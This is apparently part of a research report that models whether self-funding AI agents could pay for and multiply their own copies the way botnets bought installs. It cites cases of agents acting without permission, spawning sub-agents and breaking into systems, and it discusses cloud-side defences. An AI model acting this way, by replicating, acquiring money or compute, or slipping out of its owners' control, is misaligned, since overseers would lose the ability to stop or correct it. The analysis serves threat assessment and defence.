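- **A contest winner.** In November a developer called Vechen told Google's Gemini 4 Neon that its owner had died and that it needed nobody's permission. By his account it opened a wallet, started about 40 sub-agents and won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* relays the claim and notes that the agent ran on Vechen's own software, which he had designed to let agents schedule their work and change their code.
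- **A business run by AI.** The website Running Unattended documents an agent with $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000. It had made nothing by the end of the second day, which is too early to mean much, but its log mentions another AI-run business that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.
- **A freelance writer.** Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, describes hiring an agent that had been emailing people for paid work to cover its model costs.

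The largest of these incomes, from the blog posts, is about $29 a day. Bronsdon's $8 came from a buyer who was curious about the agent, and a thousand identical agents would soon run out of such buyers. Qu and colleagues make a similar point about earlier projects, most of which depended on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

Agents can also lose money to sellers. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that bought data for financial decisions. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 encounters. PPI affiliates could leave a service that undercounted their installs, but an agent that doesn't notice the second charge has no reason to leave.

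### Growth when copies pay rent

A botmaster pays once for each install, but a self-funding agent would have to keep paying for every copy. If c is the daily cost of running one copy, only r − c is left to reinvest, and the equation for the number of copies, A, becomes

dA/dt = (s(r − c)/p − δ)A

The symbols are those of the botnet model, except that s is now a share of the surplus and p is the cost of setting up a copy. The population grows if

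r > c + pδ/s

With c set to zero, the equation gives the reinvestment threshold for a botnet. It doesn't apply when r is below c, because the copies are then funded from savings and all stop when the money runs out.

*RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine learning research, priced an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip made for AI work, at $2. This is an accounting rate, not a cloud company's quote, but it is a reasonable starting point. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, so one H100 should be enough to run a copy. Running it around the clock would cost $48 a day.

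Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that a new copy earns nothing for its first ten days, so p is ten days' rent, or $480. After that, copies last 30 days on average, and the agent reinvests half its surplus.

| Earnings per copy per day | Surplus after rent | New copies for each one lost | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $0 | 0 | Halves in 21 days |
| $60 | $12 | 0.4 | Halves in 33 days |
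| $80 | $32 | 1 | Stays the same |
| $100 | $52 | 1.6 | Doubles in 33 days |
| $160 | $112 | 3.5 | Doubles in 8 days |

Each copy must earn $80 a day for the population to hold steady. A bot bought at ruzki's price of $1,000 per thousand, with the same lifetime and the same share reinvested, needs only less than 7 cents a day. The agent's threshold is about 1,200 times as high, mostly because of rent.

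Rent also makes growth easier to stop. At $100 a day the agent gains 1.6 copies for each one it loses, and a 20 percent drop in earnings would stop its growth. A botnet with the same replacement rate could lose 38 percent of its earnings before it stopped growing.

The threshold depends on the cost of computing. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax's figure of about $1 an hour for running its M2.5 model, or $24 a day. With the other assumptions unchanged, a copy would need to earn $40 a day. The blog-writing agent's $29 would have covered the running cost but not the cost of replacing lost copies.

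Several copies could also share one chip, since a server can answer requests from many agents in turn. If ten copies shared an H100 without slowing one another down, each would cost $4.80 a day and need to earn $8. Vechen's 40 sub-agents together earned about $4 a day. Sharing lowers the rent for each copy, but a shutdown then removes every copy on the machine at once.

Failed attempts at copying add little to the cost. In the chain of three copies, each took less than an hour, including the break-in. If only one attempt in ten worked and each failure cost an hour's rent, the nine failures would add $18 to the $480. The low success rates in the copying tests would slow a buyer only slightly, unless the failures got its accounts closed.

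They matter much more to agents that spread by breaking in. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members try to take over computing resources or recruit other AI systems. Their growth equation has the same form, additions minus losses:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of agents, τ the length of an attempt, q the chance that it succeeds, κ the average number of agents a success adds and μ the share of agents lost during the attempt. The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ, so its growth depends on hacking skill as a buyer's growth depends on surplus income. This equation describes recent events better than the purchase equation does, because the agents in the AI incidents of 2026 broke into other organisations' systems instead of buying access.

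Crawley and Tanaka then let agents work together, so that the chance of success rises with their number. The population now declines below a critical size and grows above it, even though no individual agent has improved. They call their model a toy theory and do not offer it as a prediction. If agents could also earn more per copy by working together, a population that buys its copies could have a critical size too.

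Competition works in the other direction. Identical copies offer identical services, so each new one may lower what the others can charge. Suppose a copy working alone earns $100 a day, and each of A copies earns 100/(1 + A/M), so earnings per copy halve when there are M copies. Growth then stops when earnings per copy fall to $80, which happens at M/4 copies. If M were 10,000, the population would settle at 2,500. A botnet with the same starting replacement rate and no rent would stop at about 6,250. Spam and freelance work are different markets, though, and nobody has measured M for either.

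### Sellers, owners and losses

PPI clients depend on someone else to supply the computers, and self-funding agents would too. But the PPI market could not supply suitable computers to an agent that runs its own model. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiments used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most infected home computers and TV boxes lack.

A copy could avoid needing such a chip by calling a commercial model over the internet. *personality self replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a separate threat that would probably come earlier, since the agent would copy only its instructions and memory. The copy would then depend on both a model company and whoever hosts its files. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin cited the same dependence in objecting to the claim that Automaton is sovereign, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance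 sa propre existence » avec x402*.

A PPI service has little reason to ask who is buying and may sell the same computer several times, whereas a cloud company usually gives each customer a definite share of machines it owns or leases. Other clients' malware doesn't slow the cloud machine down, and there is no unwitting owner to clean it. A copy that pays its bills and does nothing illegal might therefore last much longer than a bot, which would lower δ.

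But a cloud company can check a customer's identity, keep payment records and close an account without seizing any servers. It could remove every copy it hosts at once with a single decision, and the equation's constant removal rate doesn't describe a loss like that.

Even the small trials of 2026 needed human help. Running Unattended's human founder set up the accounts and completed banking steps that, according to the site, an AI can't legally take. Vechen ended his experiment by cutting off the agent's internet connection and its access to Google Cloud and the site where it had earned money.

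Qu and colleagues expect cryptocurrency to reduce this dependence, because controlling a wallet requires only a cryptographic key and some sellers of models and computing already accept it. The LessWrong post *personality self replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that claimed to offer agents hosting without gatekeepers. It calls the project a likely scam but considers a working version plausible within a year.

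Recovery after losses also depends on who holds the money. An agent with savings and one surviving copy could start again. The slow part might be opening new accounts, whereas for MegaD's owners it was apparently setting up servers.

An agent acting alone has no operator to arrest, which is what Caballero and colleagues recommended for PPI services. Removing every copy would do what arrests were meant to do, because the copies also manage the operation and nobody would be left to spend the savings. A botmaster who lost every bot would still be free to spend them.

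This difference disappears if a person is behind the agent, as would probably be true of the first ones. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own money, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy passes some of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who earns money from the copies has a reason to restart them after a takedown, as a botmaster does.

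Existing botnet operators can use AI more simply. Trend Micro described how a criminal who lost a control server could have an AI tool set up a replacement in a few minutes from saved instructions. This would shorten the slow part of MegaD's recovery, and no agent would need to earn money or own anything.

### Two readings of the case

Pay-per-install is good evidence that a population can persist by purchase alone, since botnets like Cutwail plausibly bought nearly all their bots. By analogy, a self-funding agent wouldn't need to be very good at hacking, and tests that only measure break-ins would miss its ability to spread by buying machines. Qu and colleagues add that the agent wouldn't have to be good at most work either, since one profitable niche would be enough.

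The analogy is much weaker on cost. Installs were cheap because they stole the use of computers and electricity that the victims paid for. An agent that rents its machines doesn't get that discount. The income of agents so far suggests that most would fall below the threshold at current prices. But running costs are falling and models are improving, and an agent doesn't need to be far above the threshold to grow. In the example, the difference between halving in 33 days and doubling in 33 days is $40 a day.

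The same history also supports a more reassuring reading, in which buyers depend on sellers and defenders can act against those sellers. Lawful cloud companies should be easier to influence than criminal services, which often moved or rebuilt after police action. A company can ask who a customer is without first catching an agent doing anything illegal. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases, requiring proof that a person is involved in sensitive transactions, and making it possible to freeze an agent's funds.

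They think such controls by cloud companies and governments affect how common these agents would be but cannot stop them altogether, since an agent can move between companies and countries. The chain experiment gives this view some support, because Air and colleagues could rent suitable machines from several smaller companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. However, they rented the machines as ordinary customers, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could have opened those accounts itself.

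PPI clients could usually find another service when one closed. An agent would need a seller that doesn't check its customers, has spare AI chips and charges little enough for the agent to make a profit. Nobody has counted the companies that meet all three conditions. If there are only a few, identity checks could work better against self-funding agents than takedowns have worked against botnets.
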